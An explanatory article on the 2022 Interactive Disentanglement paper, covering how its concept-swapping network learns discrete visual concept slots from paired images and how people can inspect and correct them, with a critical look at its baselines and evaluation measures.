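# Interactive Disentanglement (Stammer et al., CVPR 2022): learning visual concepts that people can inspect and revise

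## Why a network's concepts might need correcting

Interactive disentanglement is a way of training a neural network so that people can look at the visual concepts it has learned, correct them and add new ones. Wolfgang Stammer, Marius Memmel, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting, all at the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed it in *Interactive Disentanglement* at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2022. Their network, the interactive Concept Swapping Network (iCSN), learns from pairs of pictures that share some property and sorts what each picture shows into discrete concepts such as "blue" or "triangular".

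Interactive Disentanglement calls an attribute, such as colour or shape, a superordinate concept, and each of its values, such as blue or triangular, a basic concept. Psychologists use "basic" a little differently, for the level of generality at which people most readily learn and remember categories. The paper assumes that each object has exactly one basic concept per superordinate concept, so an object can't be both blue and red.

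### Right answers for the wrong reason

Models sometimes solve a task by using cues nobody intended. This problem, which motivates the paper, is named after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Careful examination showed that Hans was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions, and the horse stopped answering when it could not see a face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how machine-learning researchers later adopted the name.

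*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, that recognised horses well but relied partly on a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. On some of them, heat maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to an answer, highlighted the small tag in the lower left corner. Cutting the tag out considerably weakened the answer "horse", and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

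The tag is a confounder, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. Accuracy on the test pictures could not expose it, because those pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. Heat maps can also fail to expose a confounder if there are too many to look through. A deep neural network in the same study recognised horses by the horse and rider, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the picture's edge. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps by hand, and noticed it only after an automatic method grouped the maps by similarity.

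### From heat maps to concepts

Lapuschkin and colleagues urged caution about such models but did not offer a way to fix them. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) offered one, called explanatory interactive learning (XIL). In XIL, the model gives an answer and an explanation, and a person can correct either. The most interesting case is a right answer with a wrong explanation, which ordinary training would reward.

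Their main example came from plant research. Discs of sugar-beet leaf, some healthy and some infected with a fungus, lay on agar, a nutrient jelly, and a network had to pick out the infected ones from images that recorded many wavelengths of light. It reached 99% accuracy, which looked suspicious given that only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The heat maps explained the score: for infected samples the network relied on the agar, whose reflectance did in fact differ between the two groups. A plant physiologist decided that the background is always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this decision into masks and retrained the network with the loss

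$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. In the second term, the mask $A_{nd}$ marks which positions $d$ of image $n$ are background. The derivative measures how strongly the network's activity $h$ at position $d$ affects its predicted probabilities $\hat y$ for the classes $k$, where the $c_k$ are class weights. This term grows when the answer depends on the agar. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

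Correcting the network lowered its accuracy on the original images from 99% to 95%. A more informative test replaced the background with an average colour. When that average came from whole images, the uncorrected network's accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance, while the corrected network still reached 82%. When it came from the background alone, the gap was much smaller, with 81% for the uncorrected network and 87% for the corrected one. The size of the benefit therefore depends a good deal on how the confounding background is removed. A second network, trained on ordinary colour images, never fully stopped using the background.

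A mask works here because leaf and agar are in different places, but it cannot separate an object's colour from the object itself. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) bases its argument on this problem. In one toy data set, every handwritten digit has its own colour during training, and the colours change at test time. A network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. When it mistook a zero for a nine, its heat map correctly highlighted the zero but did not show that colour had caused the error.

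The next experiment used a new, harder data set, CLEVR-Hans3, made up of computer-generated scenes of several objects. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training and validation images the cube is always grey. The experiment compared a conventional image network with a two-stage model that first lists the attributes of each object and then classifies the scene from that list. Corrections to the two-stage model could therefore refer to attributes.

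| Model | Accuracy, confounded validation images | Accuracy, unconfounded test images |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, heat maps corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two-stage model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Two-stage model, concept explanations corrected | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Correcting heat maps achieved almost nothing here. On a larger version with seven classes, it raised test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, so Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting showed only that heat maps can fail badly, not that they are useless. They also tried a single general rule, that the network should always ignore grey. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%.

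This earlier work relied on labels. It used a first stage that had already learned the objects' attributes from labelled scenes, and it assumed that this stage's output was nearly perfect. A person could forbid "grey" only because the model had been taught what grey is. The 2022 paper tries to do without those labels, and it lets people act on the representation itself, the internal code in which the network stores what it has extracted from an image.

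### The argument for revisable concepts

Stammer, Memmel and colleagues argue roughly that a model trained without full labels can learn wrong or confounding concepts, and that which concepts are right depends on the task and the person and changes over time. They conclude that people should be able to understand and revise what the network has learned, and that discrete prototypes suit this better than continuous codes. Some of these steps are better supported than others.

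By 2022 it was well established that networks learn confounders, but most of the evidence came from networks trained with labels. *Interactive Disentanglement* cites the sugar-beet study, where every leaf disc had a label, and a study of Covid-19 detection from X-rays. Better evidence on networks trained without labels came in 2024 from *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues), which examined PubMedCLIP, a network that had learned to represent X-ray scans without supervision. It represented Covid-positive scans as similar because they had lettering on them. A classifier built on this representation was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans from the more varied of its two data sources. On photographs of fish, three general-purpose networks responded to the people in the picture and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann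 and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the training methods and less to the data, which suggests that collecting more images would not fix them.

Interactive Disentanglement states, without arguing for it, that the right concepts vary with the task and the person. It remarks that one task may need finer concepts than another and that new evidence may call for new concepts. This is plausible (a single "blue" is enough for sorting toy blocks but not for matching paint), and it is the paper's reason for rejecting the obvious alternative of labelling every concept in advance. But it is in tension with the paper's assumption that the feedback in its experiments was "valid". If two people can reasonably disagree about where blue ends, it is unclear whose correction is valid. Schramowski and colleagues had already listed faithful feedback among the assumptions of explanatory interactive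 learning (XIL), and conceded that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons.

If networks learn wrong concepts and people differ about the right ones, somebody has to be able to change what a network has learned. They could change its representation, its training data or its final classifier. Kauffmann and colleagues give a reason to change the representation, which is that many later models may build on it and all of them can inherit its flaws. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five ways of correcting Clever Hans classifiers on small, strongly confounded sets of images. Methods that use explanations generally did better than methods that do not, which broadly favours the Darmstadt approach. The study does not clearly support changing the representation, though, because the most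 consistent method works by adding altered images to the training data. The other four methods all need labels showing which images contain the confounder, and such labels are rarely available. A representation that encoded the confounder separately, in a form people can read, might provide them.

Another motivation is Stammer's conviction, stated as such on a personal research page, that explanation should be a two-way exchange, like a conversation. The 2020 study by Schramowski and colleagues partly supports this view. Its 106 participants watched a simulated learner whose answers improved until all were correct. When the learner's explanations settled on a wrong rule, participants withheld their trust despite the correct answers. However, they could only watch, so the study doesn't show whether correcting the learner would have restored their trust.

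### Separating properties without naming them

Before anyone can revise "blue", some part of the network's code must stand for colour. The iCSN starts from an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained without labels. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder redraws the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and redrawn pixels. It doesn't reserve any part of the code for colour, so the code may well spread colour, shape and size over all its numbers.

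Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each independent property of the data has its own part. For some years researchers tried to achieve it from images alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible in general. For two or more independent factors $z$, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$. For example, size and brightness might be independent, normally distributed numbers with equal spread. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two numbers that are also independent and normal, but each is a mixture of size and brightness. With a suitable decoder both pairs produce the same images, so the correct pair cannot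 be identified from the images alone.

The proof does not rule out that the design of a model and the structure of real data might favour the right solution in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, with six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also could not confirm that disentangled codes let later classifiers learn from fewer examples. This last result weakens a common argument for disentanglement, but not the Darmstadt group's, which concerns what people can do with the code.

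Researchers turned to weak supervision, which gives the learner some information about the factors but less than full labels. The iCSN uses a form called match pairing, in which the learner receives two images and is told which attributes they share, but not the values of those attributes. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is easier to collect pictures of different people in the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses.

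They also worked out what such supervision can guarantee, by splitting disentanglement into two conditions. The part of the code that should stand for size is *consistent* if the size of the drawn object stays fixed whenever this part does, whatever happens to the rest of the code. It is *restrictive* if changing this part alone changes only size. Disentanglement requires both, so $D(I) = C(I) \wedge R(I)$ for a set of factors $I$. If size, colour and shape are the only factors, consistency for colour and for shape together amounts to restrictiveness for size. A code that is consistent for each factor separately is therefore fully disentangled.

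Stammer, Memmel and colleagues cite these guarantees as a reason for using match pairing. But the guarantees hold for algorithms that learn by matching the whole distribution of image pairs, while the iCSN learns by swapping parts of the code between paired images and redrawing them, so experiments have to show whether it disentangles. Match pairing also needs more human knowledge than the phrase "weak supervision" may suggest. Someone has to decide that colour is an attribute worth separating and that two different shades count as the same colour, even though no one has to supply the word "blue".

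### Why prototypes

Even a disentangled code can be hard to read. Many networks that learn such codes place colour on a continuous scale, where 0.31 and 0.38 may both be blue and nothing marks where blue ends. The iCSN compares each image with a small set of learned vectors, called prototype slots, and records which one fits best. A person can then correct the network with a rule about a slot, such as that the network should never use it.

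The idea comes from psychology, which has two main accounts of how people represent a category. People may compare a new item with individual members they remember (the exemplar account) or with an average they have formed of the members (the prototype account). According to *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning*, psychologists first showed for colour that some members represent their category better than others, a finding that fits a network meant to learn a typical blue from many shades.

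People seem to use both prototypes and remembered examples. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) taught volunteers two species of cartoon animal while recording their brain activity. The volunteers were less accurate on animals that were less like the prototype of their species, as the prototype account predicts. But during learning they also did better on animals they had already studied (83% correct) than on new ones equally far from the prototype (77%), which only the exemplar account predicts. The brain recordings showed signs of both prototypes and exemplars during learning, in different regions, but only of prototypes during the final test.

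Stammer, Memmel and colleagues treat these findings as inspiration and call the roles of prototypes and exemplars an open problem. The fact that people form prototypes does not show that they will understand a network's prototypes. They compare discrete codes with continuous ones by measuring how uniformly a code represents each concept and how well a simple classifier can read the concepts from it. But they simulated the users, so they still assume that a person can understand a code that a classifier can read.

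## Training the network to give each concept its own slot

Stammer and colleagues first trained their network on simple pictures whose concepts leave little room for dispute. They made the data set themselves, and TU Darmstadt's archive holds it as *Elementary Concept Reasoning (ECR)* (2022). Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one flat geometric object at the centre of a plain background. The object is a circle, triangle, square or pentagon, large or small, and red, green, blue or yellow, which makes 32 combinations. Each colour varies randomly, so "blue" covers many shades that the network should learn to treat alike. The training set has 5,000 pairs of images, or about 300 images per combination if all are equally common. Another 2,000 images are for validation.

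ECR is an easy test because position, orientation and lighting never change, no object hides another, and every object has exactly one colour, shape and size, as the method assumes.

### From image to code

Given an image of a large blue triangle, an encoder (a convolutional network) turns its 12,288 pixel values into a vector $z$ of 512 numbers, in which colour, shape and size may be thoroughly mixed. Three read-out encoders, one for each superordinate concept, then process $z$ in parallel. Each is a single linear layer with a simple nonlinearity and produces a concept encoding $\phi_j$ of 128 numbers. The three have the same design, and only training makes one of them specialise in colour.

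Every superordinate concept $j$ also has a codebook of six prototype slots. Each slot $p_j^k$ is a vector of 128 numbers that starts out random and changes during training with the rest of the network. ECR needs only four slots for colour, four for shape and two for size. The extra slots mean nobody has to know the number of basic concepts in advance, as long as six slots are enough.

The network compares the concept encoding with each slot in its codebook by taking their dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and scaling it by a constant. With $a_{jk}$ for the scaled dot product, a first softmax step turns the six results into scores, and a second step sharpens the scores according to the temperature $\tau$:

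$$s_{jk} = \frac{\exp(a_{jk})}{\sum_{l=1}^{6}\exp(a_{jl})}, \qquad \Pi_{jk} = \frac{\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{6}\exp(s_{jl}/\tau)} .$$

Each step yields six positive numbers that add up to 1. The latent code $y = [\Pi_1, \Pi_2, \Pi_3]$ joins the three sets of weights into one list of 18 numbers. If each set selects only one slot, three of the numbers are 1 and the other fifteen are 0.

The decoder redraws the image from these 18 numbers alone, which show, for example, that the second colour slot fits best. It never receives the slot vectors themselves, whereas the decoder in many other networks with codebooks receives the best-matching vector. If the second colour slot stands for blue, the decoder therefore has to learn what blue looks like from all the images that activate that slot.

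A strict code can take only $6^3 = 216$ different values, so the decoder can draw at most 216 different pictures. Training minimises squared pixel error, so the best picture for a given code is the average of all the training images with that code. The decoder should therefore redraw an unusually dark blue triangle in a shade closer to the average blue. In this sense the slot stands for a typical blue, although nobody specified that shade.

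### Why the temperature has to fall slowly

Suppose, as an invented example, that the scaled dot products for the colour codebook are 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The first softmax step gives scores of about 0.52 for the first slot, 0.19 for the second and 0.07 for each of the other four. The final weights depend on the temperature:

| Temperature | First slot | Second slot | Each other slot |
|---|---|---|---|
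| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | practically 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The first step keeps the scores between 0 and 1, so a high temperature makes a strict choice impossible. At a temperature of 2, even a perfect match with one slot would get a weight of only about 0.25. At a temperature of 0.00001, a slot whose score is just 0.0001 above all the others gets a weight of more than 0.999.

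Stammer and colleagues trained the network for 8,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They started at a temperature of 2 and lowered it every 1,000 epochs, to 0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and finally 0.00001. The low final value matters because a soft code is continuous. If the first weight can be 0.93 for one triangle and 0.91 for another, the decoder can use the difference to distinguish their shades, or even properties unrelated to colour.

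They also warn against making the temperature very small too early. Once the choice of slot is nearly strict, a small change to an encoding or a slot changes neither the code nor the reconstruction error, so training gets little indication of how to adjust the network. An accidental early match between an image and a slot could then become permanent. The researchers ran into the same problem after training, so they raised the temperature from 0.00001 to 0.0001 to let the network still respond to corrections.

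### Swapping the shared concept

So far nothing ties one codebook to colour and another to shape. The match-pairing information, which names the attribute that two images share, enters through a swap. Suppose that the first image $x$ shows a large blue triangle and the second image $x'$ a small circle in a darker blue, so that they share only colour. The network computes a code for each and exchanges the colour parts before decoding:

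$$y = [\Pi'_{\text{colour}}, \Pi_{\text{shape}}, \Pi_{\text{size}}], \qquad y' = [\Pi_{\text{colour}}, \Pi'_{\text{shape}}, \Pi'_{\text{size}}].$$

The decoder now redraws the triangle with the colour code of the circle, and the circle with the colour code of the triangle. The training loss compares both results with the original images. For a batch of $N$ pairs it is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert x'_i-\hat x'_i\rVert^2\Big),$$

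where $\hat x_i$ and $\hat x'_i$ are the redrawn images. The loss contains no label for blue and no term that explicitly rewards disentanglement.

The swap works because it makes any information in the colour code other than colour misleading. Suppose one colour slot responds to blue triangles and another to blue circles. Swapping the colour codes of a blue triangle and a blue circle gives the triangle the slot for blue circles, which contradicts its shape code. If the decoder learns to ignore the contradiction, the distinction between the two slots is useless, and if it doesn't, the error rises. Either way, the network gains nothing by storing shape in the colour code, because the shape code already supplies it.

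Colour might instead end up in the shape code. Pairs that share only colour don't prevent this, because the swap leaves their shape codes in place. Pairs that share only shape discourage it, because swapping their shape codes would then give each object the other's colour. Training therefore needs pairs of every kind. The small codebooks also help, because six slots are too few for the sixteen combinations of shape and colour.

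The pressure to use a single slot is weaker for shades of one colour. If a spare slot separated light blue from dark blue, the decoder would receive the wrong shade after a swap between images that share colour. But the extra slot would improve reconstruction for pairs that share only shape or size, because each image keeps its own colour code. The loss alone therefore does not guarantee that all blues end up in one slot.

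Researchers had used such swaps before. In *Dual Swap Disentangling* (2018), Feng, Wang and colleagues exchanged the part of a continuous code that belonged to a shared attribute and required the decoder to restore both original images. For added pairs without labels, they swapped a random part, decoded the result, encoded it again and swapped the part back, which should recover the originals. *Zero-shot Synthesis with Group-Supervised Learning* (2020) has a similar swap for a shared attribute and another that works on any pair of images, even if they have nothing in common. The Darmstadt group's addition was to swap near-strict choices of slot instead of continuous codes.

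The training uses only swaps that should leave both pictures unchanged, so it doesn't directly test what happens when a large triangle receives the colour code of a red object. This is probably harmless on ECR. If the code is well separated, the result is the code of a large red triangle, which the decoder should know from other training images. Data without red triangles would be a harder test. Swapping is still used to separate concepts. *Bridging the gap to real-world language-grounded visual concept learning* (2025) swaps codes at random between images and compares the composite picture with a matching text description.

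### Measuring what the code contains

Stammer and colleagues use the name CSN for the network before it has received any feedback. They assessed it partly by its code variance, which is how much the latent codes differ among images that show the same concept. Low variance makes a code easier to learn to read, since all blue objects then get similar codes. The CSN's codes varied less than continuous ones, as expected of a strict code. Low variance isn't enough by itself, because a network that put every image into the same slot would have no variance but would be useless.

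The other measure is linear probing, which involves training a simple classifier to predict labels from the latent code. Stammer and colleagues used logistic regression and a decision tree (which is not linear) to predict the combination of colour, shape and size. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. They compared the CSN with several variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE encodes an image as probability distributions over a few latent variables, and a penalty keeps these distributions close to a fixed reference, usually a normal distribution.

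The beta-VAE strengthens this penalty and learns without supervision. The Cat-VAE does the same, but uses three categorical latent variables with six categories each. The Ada-VAE learns from pairs of images but must infer what the two images have in common. It treats the latent variables that differ least between them as shared and averages those variables. Another VAE received the same supervision as the CSN. The table gives average accuracy over five random starting points (seeds), including results for two variants that test the CSN's components.

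| Model | Information about pairs | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSN | shared attribute | 99.92% | 99.87% |
| VAE, same supervision | shared attribute | 97.28% | 97.88% |
| beta-VAE | none | 88.98% | 73.86% |
| Cat-VAE | none | 74.79% | 91.17% |
| Ada-VAE | pairs only | 63.39% | 74.07% |
| CSN, averaging instead of swapping | shared attribute | 68.84% | 68.81% |
| Cat-VAE with swapping | shared attribute | 60.85% | 65.71% |

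The CSN's almost perfect scores show that the information needed to identify each combination is in the code and easy to extract, but they don't show that each slot stands for one concept. Suppose a network gave each of the 32 combinations its own strict code at random, so that no slot stood for a concept such as blue. A logistic regression could still identify every combination by giving each one a high weight on its own three slots, because no other combination would match all three.

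The decision tree provides a little more evidence on this. It can make at most eight tests in a row, each on a single number in the code. If every basic concept has exactly one slot, seven tests are enough to identify any combination, because three identify the colour, three the shape and one the size. A code that spreads concepts over many slots needs more. The CSN's score of 99.92% is therefore consistent with one slot per concept, though a code with a few duplicate slots might score just as well.

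A more direct test changes one part of the code and checks what changes in the picture. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) replaces one factor of an image's code with the same factor from another image, and shows examples in which only the corresponding attribute, such as the wall colour, changes. Judging such pictures by eye is slow, so *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) swaps parts of the code many times and uses a separately trained classifier to identify what changed in the decoded result. Unlike probing, swapping would reveal a code that contained all the right information but arranged it wrongly.

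### Where the improvement comes from

The fairest comparison in the table is between the CSN and the VAE trained with the same supervision. The CSN leads by 2.6 percentage points with the decision tree and 2.0 with the logistic regression. The beta-VAE, which learned without pairs, is much further behind, so most of the CSN's advantage over it may come from knowing which attribute each pair shares. Continuous codes can use that knowledge too. If so, slots are useful less for accuracy than for letting a person point to one entry in the code and object to it.

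Averaging the two images' concept encodings, instead of swapping their codes, lowered accuracy to about 69%, with a spread of 39.4 points across the five seeds. With an average that high, a spread this large means that some runs failed badly while others did very well, so averaging can work but is unreliable. A plausible reason is that when the encodings of two blue objects match different slots, their average still produces a single colour code for both, so the loss doesn't reflect the mismatch. Swapping exposes the mismatch because each object is then represented by the other's slot.

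Adding swapping to the Cat-VAE lowered its accuracy from 74.79% to 60.85% with the decision tree and from 91.17% to 65.71% with the logistic regression, so swapping alone does not explain the CSN's success. This does not prove that the prototype slots explain it, because the Cat-VAE also had the usual VAE penalty on its codes and kept its temperature at 0.1 throughout, while the CSN's fell to 0.00001.

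All the baselines also trained for only 2,000 epochs, compared with the CSN's 8,000. With 5,000 pairs in batches of 128, the CSN took more than 300,000 training steps, while a baseline with the same batch size would have taken about 80,000. This may not matter if the baselines had stopped improving by then, but we can't tell from the published settings whether they had.

The baselines with normally distributed latent variables were also at a disadvantage because they had only three of them. A continuous code for reproducing an image has to record the exact shade as well as colour, shape and size, and four colours in many shades do not fit neatly on a single scale. The CSN's code had 18 numbers, although a strict choice of slots makes very limited use of them.

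The Ada-VAE's result seems a particularly doubtful measure of what the method can do. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), which introduced the Ada-VAE, used ten latent variables and 300,000 training steps. On dSprites, a standard set of simple shapes, one version of the Ada-VAE reached a median of 47.9% on a common measure of disentanglement, against 18.6% for the beta-VAE. On ECR, the Ada-VAE scored more than 25 points below the beta-VAE with the decision tree. The measures differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the small latent code and short training are obvious possible reasons for the Ada-VAE's low score on ECR.

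The same 2020 study found that with weak supervision the ordinary penalty, $\beta = 1$, usually works best. Stammer and colleagues used this value for the Ada-VAE but list $\beta = 4$ for everything else. If that includes the VAE with the same supervision, which is the CSN's closest rival, then that model had an unfavourable setting too, and a better one could further shrink the remaining gap of two to three points.

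Later evidence also suggests that discrete codes as such did not cause the Cat-VAE's poor results. Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, compared a modified categorical VAE with an ordinary one, without supervision, on six data sets and six measures of disentanglement. The categorical version did better in 31 of the 36 cases. Their explanation is that discrete codes are less prone to rotations that can mix size with brightness, because the codes lie on a grid and a 45-degree rotation takes them off it.

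Friede and colleagues also noticed that models whose codes had not become fully discrete tended to be less well disentangled, which supports the CSN's very low final temperature. But discreteness was far from a complete solution, since the plain categorical VAE reached a median of only 17.4% on their main measure on dSprites. They did not test codebooks of learned vectors like the CSN's. Measuring what the slots themselves contribute would require training a Cat-VAE with swapping for the full 8,000 epochs and lowering its temperature on the CSN's schedule.

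## Inspecting, correcting and extending the learned concepts

After training, a person still has to find out what each slot stands for and whether it matches a concept people use. Stammer and colleagues therefore recommend that the user review the learned concepts and decide whether to revise them.

"Interactive Disentanglement" suggests two ways to inspect what a slot has learned. The user can look at new images grouped by the slot they activate and judge whether the images in each group belong together, or have the decoder draw a typical picture for a slot. The decoder needs a complete code, so to see a colour slot the user has to combine it with a shape and a size and look at, for example, a large triangle in the network's average blue.

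A common fault is that two concepts share one slot. This is fairly easy to see, because the group contains, for example, both circles and pentagons, and the decoder's picture may be a blurred average of the two. It is harder to notice when one concept is spread over several slots. If light blue and dark blue have separate slots, each group looks consistent, and the user notices the problem only by comparing groups.

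### Reconstruction error as a warning

Some objects fit no slot because nothing like them appeared in the training data. Stammer and colleagues propose checking how well the decoder reconstructs a new image, since a large error may mean that the network lacks a concept for what the image shows. Engineers often use autoencoders this way to detect faulty products or unusual medical scans.

A small reconstruction error does not prove that an image is familiar. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear autoencoders can perfectly reproduce inputs arbitrarily far from all their training data. They also give a simple nonlinear example in which every training point has two equal coordinates. A small network can learn to reproduce the line these points lie on, and it will then reproduce a point further along that line, far beyond the training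 data, just as well. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe a similar problem with handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained only on 4, 5 and 7 can reproduce a 1 with little error, because the 1 is close to images it can produce by mixing those digits.

Neither study tested the iCSN, which has some protection because its strict code limits the decoder to at most 216 pictures. Any image unlike all of them must produce a large error. Bouman and Heskes mention a related remedy, adding a memory module to an autoencoder. This can limit the unwanted reconstructions but severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct anything.

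The greater danger for the iCSN is probably a large reconstruction error on familiar images. Yamaç and colleagues identify the loss of normal variation as the opposite way such detectors fail. The iCSN discards shades by design, so an unusually dark blue triangle produces an error even though blue is a known concept. Suppose a new kind of object has a spot covering 4% of its area. If the decoder leaves out the spot, the squared error is no greater than if it got the shade of the whole object wrong by a fifth of the contrast between spot and object. No single threshold would then separate new concepts from ordinary shades. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that the reconstruction loss might not suffice for learning fine-grained concepts.

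### Turning an objection into a training penalty

A user who has found a fault can make two kinds of correction to the code: "never use this slot" and "these images belong in that slot". Stammer and colleagues translate each into a squared-error penalty. If $y_{i,jk}$ is the weight that image $i$ gives to slot $k$ of codebook $j$, the penalties are

$$L_{\text{never}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_{i,jk}-0\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{belongs}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big(y_{i,jk}-1\big)^2 .$$

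The first sum runs over all $N$ images in a batch, and the second only over the set $S$ of images the user has assigned to the slot. The researchers add the penalty to the original reconstruction loss and train the network further on the original images.

The weights in a codebook add up to 1, so assigning an image to a slot is a stronger correction than forbidding a slot. A weight of 1 on the assigned slot leaves nothing for the others, whereas forbidding a slot moves its images to other slots without specifying which. If the user forbids a spare slot for light blue, those images will probably move to the main blue slot, because its learned vector is likely to be the next best match. The penalty would be just as low if they moved to green, so the reconstruction loss has to discourage that.

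Both corrections depend on raising the temperature $\tau$ from 0.00001 to 0.0001. When only two slots compete and one leads by a score difference $\Delta$, its weight is $\Pi = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau})$, which changes with $\Delta$ at the rate $\Pi(1-\Pi)/\tau$. For a lead of 0.001, this rate is about $4\times10^{-39}$ at the old temperature, which is too small to train on, and about 0.45 at the new one. The weight is still above 0.9999 at the new temperature, so the code stays nearly strict.

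The signal disappears again if the lead grows to 0.01, even at the higher temperature. This suggests that a correction acts directly only on images whose best two slots are almost tied. It could still affect other images indirectly, because all images pass through the same encoders.

### Correcting the five networks

Stammer and colleagues tried this procedure on all five trained CSNs. For each, they looked at the codes of 32 images, one for every combination of colour, shape and size. They called a slot primary if it was active in most examples of a concept, and secondary if it was never or rarely active. They then penalised all use of the secondary slots.

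Because this rule also forbids slots that never appear in the 32 examples, it removes duplicate slots even if the examples do not reveal them. On other data, it could remove a valuable concept. A concept present in 1% of images would be missing from a random sample of 32 about 72% of the time, and the user would then forbid its slot. ECR has no rare concepts, and the researchers could choose one image per combination only because they already knew all the combinations.

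In two of the five networks, pentagons and circles shared a slot. A regular pentagon drawn inside a circle covers 76% of it, compared with 64% for a square and 41% for an equilateral triangle, so of the other shapes in ECR, the pentagon probably produces the smallest squared pixel error when confused with a circle. The researchers used the true labels to find every pentagon in the training set and assigned them all to an empty slot. If the four shapes are equally common, that means about 2,500 labelled images. A user without those labels could start from the images in the shared slot, but would still have to sort thousands of circles and pentagons or hope that a smaller sample was enough.

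After the corrections, both classifiers identified the combination of colour, shape and size perfectly in all five networks. Before, the decision tree's accuracy was 99.92% and the logistic regression's was 99.87%. Code variance fell to nearly zero. The researchers take this as evidence that the code is easy to revise.

The gain in accuracy is tiny because accuracy was already close to its maximum. On a set of 2,000 images, it would amount to two or three images. The researchers also report no comparison with a network that received the same further training without feedback, so extra training alone might have removed the last errors. The fall in code variance is better evidence that the feedback had an effect, at least for the rule about secondary slots, because using one slot for all blue objects makes their codes alike.

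### How probing can miss a shared slot

The pentagons raise a more serious question about the measurements. Suppose that a network gave pentagons and circles identical codes whenever their colour and size matched. Half of all images show one of these two shapes, and for those a classifier could only guess, so its accuracy could not exceed about 75%. With two such networks and three perfect ones, the average would be at most

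$$\frac{3\times 100\% + 2\times 75\%}{5} = 90\% .$$

The decision tree's reported average was 99.92%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, so none of the five networks can have scored below about 99.8%. The classifiers could therefore still distinguish pentagons from circles, even though a person saw both in the same slot. The difference was probably recorded elsewhere in the code, but this is an inference from the published numbers, and Stammer and colleagues do not discuss it.

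One possible place is the size codebook, which has six slots for only two sizes. A network could use a spare slot for large pentagons, since swapping would penalise this only in pairs that share size. Alternatively, the shape codes may not have been completely strict, and the codes for pentagons may have put a slightly different weight on some other shape slot, which a decision tree could detect and a person might overlook.

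Either way, probing did not reveal a fault that was visible on inspection. Code variance has a similar weakness, because it is zero for the shape code if all pentagons and all circles activate the same slot. It would rise if large pentagons had their own size slot, but that would indicate a problem with size rather than shape. So neither measure confirms that the correction moved the pentagons as intended. Counting the pentagons that activate their new slot before and after the correction would have been more informative.

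There are measures that take the arrangement of a code into account. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, distinguish *informativeness*, which is how accurately a classifier can recover a factor from the code, from *disentanglement* and *completeness*. Disentanglement is high if each entry of the code helps to predict only one factor, and completeness is high if a single entry is enough to predict each factor. Both are calculated from a matrix $R$, in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of entry $i$ for predicting factor $j$. For a code with $L$ entries, the completeness of factor $j$ is

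$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij} .$$

Eastwood and colleagues describe a code that mixes all the factors equally in every entry. A linear classifier recovers the factors from it perfectly, yet the code's disentanglement is zero.

In the iCSN's code of 18 numbers, a concept with its own slot could have a completeness of 1. If a classifier had to rely equally on a shape slot and a size slot to recognise pentagons, the completeness for pentagons would drop to 0.76, while accuracy could remain perfect. These scores are imperfect because they depend on which slots the classifier uses. For example, in a strict code with one slot per size, a classifier can infer "large" either from the slot for large being active or from the slot for small being inactive.

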